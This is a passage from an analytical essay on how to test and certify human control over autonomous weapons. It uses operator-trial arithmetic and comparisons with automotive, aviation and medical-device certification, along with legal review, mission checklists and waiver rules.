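The project can't estimate the correlation from a trial without misses, because the correlation appears only in how misses cluster. It has to use earlier, harder trials in which people did fail. The formula is also approximate and ignores similarities between scenes. If all 12 operators judge the same five recordings, a minibus that is easy to judge produces 12 successes, but the trial has sampled only five situations.

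### Errors that are too common

In a trial, one in five target nominations might be wrong, compared with one in a hundred in service. Frequent errors keep operators suspicious, as in the experiments with displays, so the trial makes them look better at catching errors than they would be in service.

If 20 operators each judged 20 wrong nominations, presented at the real rate, and spent 45 seconds on each nomination, right or wrong, the trial would take 25 hours per operator. That is a long trial, but perhaps a reasonable one for a weapon that will be in service for twenty years.

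Operators tend to miss fewer errors when errors are frequent, and it is cheaper to measure this effect and correct for it than to run the main trial at the lower error rate expected in service. Suppose that in a small trial operators miss 2 per cent of errors when one nomination in five is wrong and 6 per cent when one in a hundred is. The project should then expect the miss rate to triple in service. To allow for that, it would raise the pass mark in the main trial from 95 per cent to 98.3. Meeting that mark takes 179 independent trials without a miss.

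### What carmakers do with 20 drivers

Carmakers already put numbers on human control. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, grades each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and whether the driver or other people nearby could avoid the harm. The third grade, *controllability*, is C1 if at least 99 per cent of drivers could usually avoid the harm, C2 if at least 90 per cent could, and C3 if fewer could. Schildbach (2018) explains in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* that the standard draws on decades of practice in aerospace and other industries.

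The grade affects how carefully the manufacturer has to build the electronics. For a potentially fatal hazard in everyday driving, C3 requires the strictest of four levels of rigour, C2 the second strictest and C1 the third. Evidence that drivers can cope with the hazard therefore saves the manufacturer work. A weapons standard that copied this rule would share a weakness of MIL-STD-882, where overestimating an operator can reduce the checks on the software.

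The standard's guidance accepts a trial in which 20 out of 20 drivers succeed as support for a C2 grade. As the guidance notes, this result shows with 95 per cent confidence only that at least 85 per cent of drivers would succeed. By the arithmetic above, showing 90 per cent would take 29 drivers, all of them successful. The guidance also states that a trial for C1, the grade that relies most on the driver, may need too many people to be feasible.

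EUCAR (2022), the European carmakers' research council, has a code of practice for cars that drive themselves until they ask the driver to take over. Experts assess controllability on a prototype during design, and the final sign-off can rest on trials with ordinary customers, expert assessments or both. The code's questions include whether drivers notice the request quickly enough to react, whether they can foresee the system's limits in fog or when animals are on the road, and whether other road users, who may not know that the car is automated, can cope with its behaviour. Unlike a pedestrian, who may be able to step out of the car's way, the children in the minibus can do nothing to avoid a missile.

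The comparison also makes weapons look easier to control than they are, because a driver feels at once when a car pulls to one side, whereas a wrong target label looks the same as a right one. ISO 26262 covers only hazards from malfunctioning electronics, but software can label a minibus a tank without any malfunction. A companion standard from ISO (2022) covers hazards from poor specification or poor performance, so it is the closer model for target recognition.

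### When nobody is watching

This arithmetic doesn't help with a weapon that runs for a while without an operator. Participants in NATO's HFM-322 workshop discussed several ways to test one. Miller's *ethical neglect tolerance* is how long a system can run unattended, or how far conditions can drift from those its planners expected, before the chance of an ethical violation exceeds a limit. The limit has to apply to the chance of a single violation because nobody can undo a wrongful shooting, whereas an operator can restore a drone's performance after it slips.

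Suppose simulations show that each time a civilian approaches the unattended fuel-depot robot, the chance that it shoots is 1 in 10,000 on a clear night and 1 in 1,000 in fog. The army sets the limit at 1 in 1,000 for each period without supervision.

| Place and weather | Civilians approaching | Time before the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Depot, clear | 1 an hour | 10 hours |
| Depot, fog | 1 an hour | 1 hour |
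| Edge of a village, clear | 20 an hour | 30 minutes |
| Edge of a village, fog | 20 an hour | 3 minutes |

This is easier to test in one respect, because the trial needs no operators and a computer can run it faster than real time. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of wrongful shots is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 simulated approaches without one. But the simulation includes only the civilians its programmers imagined, so it may leave out people carrying objects that could be mistaken for weapons, such as an umbrella or a rake.

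Ethical neglect tolerance helps a commander decide how long supervision can safely lapse, but it does not measure how much control anyone has. A sufficiently reliable robot could run for a year without reaching that limit, even though nobody would be controlling it.

The same is true of the process in Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven's *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI* (2023). They work at TNO, the Dutch research organisation where van Diggelen also works. In their process, a team of lawyers, legislators, ethicists, soldiers, engineers, AI developers and campaigners first assesses how a system could cause unintentional harm in a given place. The team then agrees on goals and values and, where necessary, turns them into a mathematical model of harm. Simulations show whether harm stays below an acceptable level across many situations. If it does, the team may declare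 the system fit for a first deployment and check it periodically afterwards. This is a sensible safety process, but a system could keep harm low without people having much control over it.

### Finding the cases to test

*Moral hazard analysis* adapts the hazard list used in safety engineering to cover moral harms. It is unrelated to moral hazard in insurance. For each function of the weapon, analysts ask how it could wrong someone even if it worked as designed, who could prevent that, and how to test whether that person would.

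Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, in *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, provide a scenario to practise on. Suicide bombers have been attacking an urban base in cars that look like civilian traffic and speed up near the gate. The base commander installs rapid-fire guns that shoot automatically inside a set zone once a human guard has given the order. The zone is so cramped that the base's own staff sometimes have to be in it. Heijnen and colleagues name two risks, that the guns hit bystanders and that the guard misjudges a car in either direction. An analyst could turn them into tests:

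| What could go wrong | Who could prevent it | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| A driver speeds up because he is frightened or ill | The guard | Mix harmless speeding cars with attacks |
| Someone walks into the zone after the guard's order | The guard, if the guns can still stop | Send a dummy into the zone after the order |
| The guard hesitates and a bomb gets through | Whoever planned the approach road | Measure how far away the car was when the guard could first judge it |

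In the third case, the test may show that the base needs a longer approach road rather than a quicker guard.

*Formal methods* use mathematical proofs to check software. An engineer could prove that no sequence of inputs makes the robot's program send a fire command after it has received a cancel command, or that a munition's program always ends its search after 31 minutes. A trial can't show this, because it covers only the sequences that testers tried. But these proofs help only if the cancel command reaches the program and the clock is right. Nobody can prove that a camera will recognise a school minibus, because nobody has a mathematical definition of one. A proof about the program also doesn't cover what the operator notices.

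Simulated scenarios can test the operator and the weapon together, and testers learn more if the scenarios get harder step by step. Elands and colleagues illustrate their process with a story that would suit such a test. A commander is defending a UN compound against dozens of small drones carrying grenades while villagers flee towards it. She uses her own drone to see where the villagers are, and shoots down only the attacking drones that are not above them. Then the video fails. She can keep shooting and risk hitting villagers, stop and let the drones through, or switch to automatic mode. That mode still gets data from her drone and will not attack anything above people, but it is less accurate than a skilled operator. She chooses automatic. Then refugees report that rocket launchers are gathering in the village, and she has to decide whether to send her only camera there.

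At each step she has less information and more to lose. All three of her options after the video fails are defensible, so a tester cannot simply mark her choice right or wrong. It would be fairer to check whether she knew what the automatic mode would and would not do, whether she had time to compare the options, and whether the system then did what she chose.

When test cases have a known right answer, testers can score operators at each level of difficulty. Suppose operators stop 99 per cent of attacks on a minibus in the open, 98 per cent when trees half hide it, 96 per cent in smoke, and 81 per cent in smoke after the second camera has failed. A test in smoke with the second camera working would not have shown how much operators depend on it. The project can now design the weapon to hold fire when that camera fails. Testers can find the difficulty at which performance breaks down in fewer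 trials by making the next case harder after each success and easier after each miss.

### Experiments that tried to measure control

Researchers at TNO have also tried to measure control itself. TNO's *Meaningful human control in defence applications* mentions a laboratory test of the degree of human control. The published experiments use medical triage, which, like weapon use, is urgent and morally difficult. They start from the premise, given in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021), that software has no legal position, so people have to answer for a team's breaches of ethical guidelines and need control to do so.

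The fullest report is by Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025). In February 2021, during the second wave of COVID-19, they had 21 people without medical training play a hospital doctor in an imaginary crisis. In each round, 16 patients arrived in quick succession, and the participant sent each one to intensive care (three beds), an ordinary ward (six beds) or home. Participants did the first round alone, then three more with software, in random order. In one of these the software advised them, in another it shared the patients with them, and in the other it handled every patient by itself according to rules and values fixed beforehand, which is a form of prior control.

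Van den Bosch and colleagues divided control into three parts.

| Part | How they measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective control: people feel in control | Ratings of control, and of contentment with four of their decisions | No clear difference between the four rounds |
| Normative control: the team follows the guidelines | Share of decisions that an experienced ambulance nurse judged to comply | 54% overall; highest when people and software shared the patients, lowest when people worked alone |
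| Moral control: the team follows the person's own values | Match between decisions and values the participant had stated | Close to zero in every round |

They conclude that the first two measures can detect differences between designs. This overstates what the first can do, because ratings of control barely changed. The differences were in how believable participants found the task, how much they liked it and how heavily the decisions weighed on them. Participants felt less moral burden when the software decided everything. In the earlier TNO study, medical experts also tended to distance themselves from the software's decisions, although the researchers had told them to stay critical. A commander may feel at ease with an autonomous weapon because she no longer thinks of its decisions as hers.

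The normative score did change clearly, but it is doubtful whether it measures control. People working alone made every decision themselves, so they had as much control as anyone could, yet they scored lowest. The score is better evidence of how good the decisions were, though it can mislead there too, because the nurse judged each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were free. Van den Bosch and colleagues think that some participants deliberately sent a very ill but fit patient to the ward to keep an intensive-care bed for someone worse. That sensible decision could count as a breach. Military testers who check each attack separately against the rules of engagement could make the same mistake.

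The moral score failed as a measure. Before the rounds with software, participants had answered simple questions, such as whether married people with children should get priority. Van den Bosch and colleagues suspect that these answers were too shallow to reflect anyone's real values. When the software handled every patient, it used a model of the participant's stated values, yet its decisions still did not match those values on this scale, which also points to a fault in the measure.

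All three scores measure whether people agree with an outcome, which they can do by luck. Testers can avoid this problem by planting a wrong nomination, in which the machine proposes an attack that should not happen. If the weapon then holds fire, the operator has changed the outcome.

*Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* describes a focus group in which five experts discussed how to quantify control when robots hand moral decisions to people. The group thought it most useful to quantify tracing, the condition that an outcome leads back to someone who understood the system, using situation awareness and performance as objective evidence. This would give testers something to measure, but the proposal comes only from a discussion and still needs to be tested in an experiment.

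### When the test becomes a formality

When a contract depends on a test result, the supplier has a reason to train operators for the test rather than for combat. Suppose the test requires operators to stop 59 wrong nominations in a row. Operators who stop only 90 per cent of wrong nominations have a 0.2 per cent chance of passing. If the supplier's course has already shown them 40 of the 59 scenes, and they get all of those right, their chance rises to 14 per cent. Testers can prevent this by drawing scenes at random from a large library that the supplier has never seen.

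People may also perform well only on the day of the trial. Under EUCAR's code, manufacturers keep checking after sales begin, for instance whether drivers are losing skills or misusing the system. An army could do the same with unannounced drills. If operators stop 98 per cent of wrong nominations in the official trial and 88 per cent in a surprise drill six months later, the trial result no longer describes them. Heijnen and colleagues complain that committees and debates about military AI are often one-time events, and they want feedback from operations to reach designers and regulators throughout a system's life.

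Critics also worry that the number will replace judgment, because a commander with a pass certificate may stop asking whether the weapon suits a particular street on a particular day. This worry is reasonable, and no choice of test scenes removes it. But a vague word such as "adequate" becomes a formality more easily than a test that requires 59 stops out of 59, which a project can fail.

Failing the test has to have consequences, and whether it does depends on who runs the test. In the process that Elands and colleagues propose, the team that agrees on the goals and values also decides whether the system is fit to deploy. They acknowledge that no institution yet exists to check whether such a team represents everyone it should.

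## Can a weapon be certified as controllable, or only judged in use?

After operators pass a trial, someone must decide what the result permits. *Certification* is a formal finding by an authority, on stated evidence, that a system meets set criteria. Regulators already approve airliner cockpits and medical devices partly on how well people can use them, and a defence ministry could do the same for a weapon and its crew. But many lawyers and officers hold that control depends on the mission, the orders and the circumstances at the time, so a trial on a test range cannot establish it.

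### How regulators certify cockpits and medical devices

Since 2013, US aviation rule 25.1302, *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* (eCFR), has required airliner manufacturers to show that trained pilots can safely perform every task the cockpit equipment is for. The controls and information have to suit the urgency, frequency and duration of those tasks. The equipment has to behave predictably, let the crew intervene and, as far as practicable, help them manage the mistakes a designer can reasonably expect. Most of this could go into a weapons requirement with "operator" in place of "pilot".

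The rule contains no numbers. The manufacturer and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agree on the evidence for each aircraft, and the FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013) lists the options. The manufacturer can point to a similar design the agency has already approved, describe the new one, or do calculations, for example to check whether pilots between 1.58 and 1.91 metres tall can reach every control. It can also run its own trials in a mock-up or simulator, or test the finished equipment with an FAA official present. More novel, complex and interconnected designs need more rigorous evidence.

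Elish found no certification that covered whether pilots can take over from an autopilot in the time available. Rule 25.1302 narrows that gap, but it lets the manufacturer assume a trained crew and leaves the training to other rules. An authority that certified weapons would have to examine both the equipment and the operators' training.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ties its judgment more closely to particular people and places. Its *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) aims for devices that are safe and effective for "the intended users, uses, and use environments". A drug pump might therefore be acceptable for hospital nurses but not for a patient's daughter at home. At the end of development, the manufacturer watches people perform the *critical tasks*, where a mistake could cause serious harm. According to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates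 Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA revised the guidance in August 2026 but kept this core approach, including the need to test representative users from each distinct group.

For medical devices, the FDA gives more weight to how severe a use error would be than to how likely it is. It reasons that likelihood is very hard to estimate and that many errors are found only by watching people use the device. The same reasoning would suit weapons, because their worst errors may be too rare to appear in a trial.

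Both agencies judge something that depends on people without first defining control, which is a good argument for doing the same with weapons. The comparison is weakest when it comes to the enemy, who will look for conditions outside the certificate and try to create them. An airline can keep its aircraft out of conditions that the designers did not plan for, and a nurse has no opponent.

### Cummings's two certificates

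Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot and a professor of robotics, would certify something different, arguing in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that people in combat are often in no position to exercise control. She gives two examples. In April 1994, American F-15s over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but another controller on the same aircraft, who was talking to the fighters, did not know. In May 1999, an American bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away, but the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates and no reviewer caught the mistake.

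The F-15 pilots had very little time to identify a moving target. Teams of analysts usually spend days or weeks planning attacks on fixed targets such as the warehouse, so the key decision comes long before the flight. Cummings concludes that people exercise control most meaningfully when they decide in advance what to attack and under what conditions.

She therefore proposes "meaningful human certification" at two points. A senior official who approves a target certifies that it is legitimate, and under what conditions. The manufacturer and the military certify the weapon. For moving or unexpected targets, they would have to prove that the weapon identifies targets, responds to events and respects the rules of engagement significantly better than people do in similar circumstances. She would also end the American practice of protecting manufacturers from liability for battlefield accidents.

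A Tomahawk missile aimed at a well-mapped building already meets her standard. In 2019 she thought that weapons relying on machine learning to recognise targets fell far short of it. Image recognition has improved since then. Under her proposal, a weapon that came to outperform people would meet the standard, and she thinks armed forces would then be obliged to use it.

The proposal's great merit is that it puts the burden of proof on people who have time to think and money for tests. But "better than humans" doesn't specify which humans. Suppose a weapon wrongly attacks 5 per cent of the civilian vehicles it meets. Operators like A, with four minutes and an independent view, wrongly attack 2 per cent, and operators like B, with eight seconds and a label, 30 per cent. The weapon is worse than the first group and much better than the second. An army could therefore get its autonomous weapon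 certified by giving its human operators too little time and information to judge well.

Neither of her certificates covers the operators, so a weapon could earn both even if the crew launching it had no idea when it fails. The medical approach would fill this gap, because testers would try the operators and the weapon together in a stated context and certify the joint result. The certificate could also record how that result changes outside the context, so that a crew would know how much a fault such as a failed camera affects its performance. In an earlier invented trial, operators stopped 96 per cent of attacks on a minibus in smoke, but only 81 per cent once the second camera had failed.

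### Ekelhof's pilot

In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, Ekelhof (2019) argues that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe what people do in military operations. She would move the question away from the operator altogether. She had already made this argument on the ICRC's blog, drawing on conversations with more than 50 practitioners. Her example is the mission that Umbrello later used, in which a pilot bombs a military compound at night, in heavy rain, without seeing it.

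Before take-off, the pilot receives a package with a description of the target compound, its coordinates, the points to hit, the recommended bombs, the weather and an estimate of the harm to civilians. Lawyers, intelligence staff and a commander have already dealt with the law and the risk to civilians, so the pilot only has to load the coordinates, fly there and release the bomb. If the risk to civilians is low, the pilot may strike without asking for approval. Because the pilot sees so little, the military may need other people's observations to assess the damage.

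The pilot never gathers intelligence or analyses the law. A pilot who waits over an area for targets to appear may not even know what kind of target it is. Ekelhof concludes, as Umbrello did after her, that control belongs to the whole organisation. If so, an examiner who tested only the pilot and the aircraft would certify the part of the mission where people decide least. The staff have to make a new judgment about the target for each strike. The embassy bombing supports her emphasis on the staff, because a bomb of the same type as in her example went where people had sent it.

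The British phrase "context-appropriate human involvement" also suggests that control has to be judged in use, because somebody must assess the context to decide how much involvement is right. Trabucco, in Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway*, adds that the law of armed conflict already requires combatants to gather information about the place, the target and the weapon's effects. A commander then decides whether an autonomous weapon suits the operation.

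Amoroso and Tamburrini criticise a Dutch version of this view, that commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack. They call it "largely unhelpful" for targets of opportunity, which nobody planned to attack. The criticism is weaker against Ekelhof, who accepts that the pilot's role may be very different in such missions.

A more serious difficulty is that commanders need facts they cannot collect in a command post. Before giving Operator B his twenty drones, a commander can judge how much the targets matter and who lives near them. But it takes a trial to find out that operators working at that pace approve 30 per cent of wrong labels. Without that figure, the commander will probably guess too low, because Operator B looks busy and competent.

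### Four changes after the trial

A new theatre can make a sound certificate misleading. Suppose an authority certifies a drone and its operators in a desert, where 10 of every 1,000 target nominations are wrong and the operators stop 98 per cent of the wrong ones. One nomination in 5,000 then leads to a wrongful attack. In a crowded town, 100 in 1,000 are wrong, and the operators stop only 85 per cent of them because the streets are harder to read. The same drone and crew now make 75 wrongful attacks per 5,000 nominations. The commander would know that the town was harder, but probably not that wrongful attacks would be 75 times as frequent. If the certificate specifies that it applies to the desert, anyone can at least see that it does not cover the town.

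A software update raises the question of how much a weapon can change before it should lose its certificate. *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (Lenz, 2026) describes the FDA's procedure for modified medical devices. The manufacturer first asks whether the change affects the user interface, users, uses, environment, training or labelling. If so, the manufacturer checks whether the change affects any critical task or creates a new one. The manufacturer then considers the interface's history, its complexity and the existing safeguards to decide whether to submit results from a trial with users. A weapons authority would also need to ask whether the machine now makes different mistakes, since an update can cause this without changing the screen.

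The authority should also have engineers compare each new version with the one that operators used in the trial. Suppose it borrows the rule for requalifying operators and exempts from a new trial any update that changes less than 1 per cent of the labels. If engineers compare each version with the one before, twenty small updates could change nearly a fifth of the labels without a new trial.

Retesting after every update would take up much of the operators' time. If each operator needs 25 hours for a realistic trial and an update arrives every two weeks, operators would spend nearly a third of their working time on trials.

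When a weapon's communications link is jammed, its behaviour is better certified in advance than judged in use. No commander or lawyer can see the scene to judge it, but testers can repeatedly jam the link on a range to check that the weapon holds fire. The commander still has to judge whether to launch the weapon towards the jamming.

Joining several approved systems causes trouble for both certifiers and commanders. The FAA warns that two features it approved on separate aircraft may be incompatible on the same flight deck, and rule 25.1302 covers equipment "individually and in combination". An airliner's manufacturer decides what goes into the cockpit, but army units connect whatever systems they have. Ten approved systems can form 45 pairs and more than a thousand combinations of two or more.

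Workload also adds up across systems. If one system keeps an operator busy 45 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, each is within a 70 per cent limit, but together they exceed it. The shooting down of the helicopters over Iraq shows how people can lose control where units have to work together. The fighters, the radar aircraft and the helicopters all belonged to the same operation, yet one government investigation counted 130 human errors behind it. An authority cannot test every combination of systems, but it can list the ones it has tested and require the weapon to ignore target labels from any other source.

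### What a legal review can decide

States that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must already review new weapons under Article 36, from which the campaign group takes its name. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

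A reviewer under Article 36 can find that a weapon is unlawful in all circumstances, for example because nobody can aim it at a military target, or that it is lawful only with restrictions. The reviewer considers the weapon's expected use and does not have to anticipate every misuse. Article 36 does not mention operators or set a standard for their performance, and states do not have to publish the results of their reviews.

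The word "method" gives reviewers more scope than they might use, because assigning twenty armed drones to one operator is arguably a method of warfare. After seeing the trial results, a reviewer could accept the drones at six attack requests per ten minutes and reject them at Operator B's rate of about 67. A reviewer who received only the missile's specifications would not know how many drones each operator would control.

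No reviewer can decide in advance whether an operator will be awake on a particular night, or whether a particular attack would harm too many civilians. Those judgments remain the duty of the people who plan and carry out the attack. A weapon can also pass its review even if no one has asked whether its crew controls it. *Taming Killer Robots*, by the US Air Force lawyer Cook, finds that autonomous weapons do not by their nature violate the law of war, but recommends adding a requirement for meaningful human control.

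### A certificate with limits

Certification supplies measurements that commanders cannot make, and commanders see circumstances that no trial included. The best arrangement is therefore a certificate that covers only stated operators, ratios, tempo and surroundings, together with a check before each mission. For an armed drone unit, the certificate might look like this:

| Subject | Invented limit | What takes the unit outside it |
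|---|---|---|
| Operators | Crews who have passed the drill on software version 4 | Version 5, until the crews requalify |
| Ratio and tempo | Eight drones and six attack requests in ten minutes for each operator | A ninth drone or a seventh request |
| Environment | Open country, in daylight and clear air | A town, smoke or darkness |
| Link | Live video with a delay of under two seconds | Jamming, after which the drones hold fire |
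| Connected systems | Two named types of reconnaissance drone | Target labels from any other source |

Software can enforce the limits on versions, requests, delays and connections, but a person has to judge whether a village with six houses counts as open country.

Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, suggests what the check before a mission could include. Deveraux complains that American policy explains how to develop autonomous weapons but gives commanders little help in using them. The short directive on such weapons uses the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times. Under the proposed rules, staff would use a checklist covering the flight paths, the area for attacks, how long the weapon may run without human contact, which targets it may attack in each phase of the operation, and why the unit needs autonomy. Operators would qualify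 through classes and evaluated simulations. The level of command that could release the weapon would range from a battalion for the least controversial systems to a joint task force for those that operate deep in enemy territory.

Part of the check is arithmetic. If a rural road carries 200 vehicles an hour and the software flags one in four, the staff can expect 50 attack requests an hour, or about eight in ten minutes. That is too many for one certified operator, so they need a second operator or a quieter road. They also need to find out whether it is market day, which the certificate does not cover, and the commander still has to decide whether the target is worth the risk.

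The checklist is more useful than the theory behind it. Deveraux holds that people always control autonomous weapons because they design them and decide when and where to use them, and wants the Pentagon to define the loop so broadly that no weapon could fall outside human control. Every weapon would then pass a test of control, so the certificate would be worthless.

Boardman and McNeish reproduce a framework by Verdiesen and colleagues that helps to show where each check belongs. It has three layers and three periods. Boardman and McNeish give examples for each combination, including these:

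| Layer | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Legal review, standards | Rules of engagement, legal advice to commanders | Evaluation of policy |
| People and procedures | Training, division of work | Recording who is accountable, monitoring compliance | Analysis of incidents, reports of misuse |
| Engineering | Testing, analysis of possible failures | Limits for each mission, rapid retests after changes | Retraining the software on mission data |

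The certificate belongs in the "before" column, but all four hard cases can arise during deployment. The process also returns to the start after the bottom-right entry, because software retrained on mission data needs a new comparison with the version that operators tested. A ministry can use the grid to look for empty cells, but it still has to decide how good each check must be and who can stop a mission that fails one.

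### Who can refuse, and who can waive

A certificate makes refusal easier for operators, because someone asked to exceed the certified tempo can cite the limit instead of defending a private doubt to a superior. Refusing a whole mission is harder, because the officer who checks it against the certificate usually wants it to go ahead. The ministry therefore needs someone outside that officer's command who can refuse the mission.

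*Borrowing from Airworthiness* (Fugger, 2020), a staff-college paper by a Canadian major, uses the Canadian forces' system for approving military aircraft as a model for autonomous weapons. In that system, one authority is responsible for design and maintenance, another for flying and training, and a third investigates when something goes wrong. For autonomous weapons, Fugger would appoint a civilian as the technical authority, because military specialists change jobs too often to keep up their expertise. Senior officers in each service would be responsible for how their forces use the weapons. Fugger also notes that a weapon that learns may be less safe after a mission than before it, so its certificate might have to lapse after every mission. It would be simpler to forbid learning during operations.

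The Canadian system has a principle called "Primacy of Operations" that lets commanders weigh safety against the needs of the mission. Someone with the authority must accept any reduction in safety, and the system requires a record of it. Fugger would give commanders the same flexibility with autonomous weapons, even when the risk is extremely high. The practical argument is that officers will break a rule with no exceptions if the enemy is about to overrun their base, whereas a waiver would record who accepted the risk and why.

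But a commander who sends up an aircraft with a doubtful part mainly endangers its crew, who serve under the same command, while one who sends armed drones into a town they have not been tested for also endangers the people who live there. A waiver also cannot lift the legal duties to verify targets and take precautions, and a unit working outside its certificate has no trial results to show that it can meet those duties.

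Wartime urgency would probably produce many waivers. The American directive already allows waivers of its senior review, and a certificate with narrower limits would give commanders more reasons to request one. An enemy can add to the pressure by using decoys. If one operator is limited to six requests in ten minutes, ten decoy trucks will exceed the limit, and the drones may hold fire while the real convoy passes. Keeping two more qualified operators on call would raise the limit to 18, which is better than a waiver but costs more.

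Deveraux warns that if only the most senior officials can release a weapon, units will hardly be able to use it. The same applies to waivers. The officer who grants them should be senior enough not to depend on the mission's success, and close enough to answer within the hour. A rule could read:

> A waiver SHALL name the limit it lifts, the reason and the officer who accepts the risk. It SHALL lapse after [24] hours, and the unit SHALL report it to the certifying authority within [2] days.

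The reports show when the certificate no longer describes what the unit does. If a unit flies 40 of its 100 missions in a month under waivers, the authority should test its operators in the conditions where they actually fight, or withdraw the certificate. Deveraux proposes a mishap database like the one the Pentagon keeps for aviation safety, but wrongful attacks may be too rare, or too hard to confirm, for a useful comparison between ordinary and waived missions. Wrong labels that operators caught in time should be much more common. If a unit's operators catch fewer of them under waivers, the drop shows how much the waivers impair their ability to catch errors.
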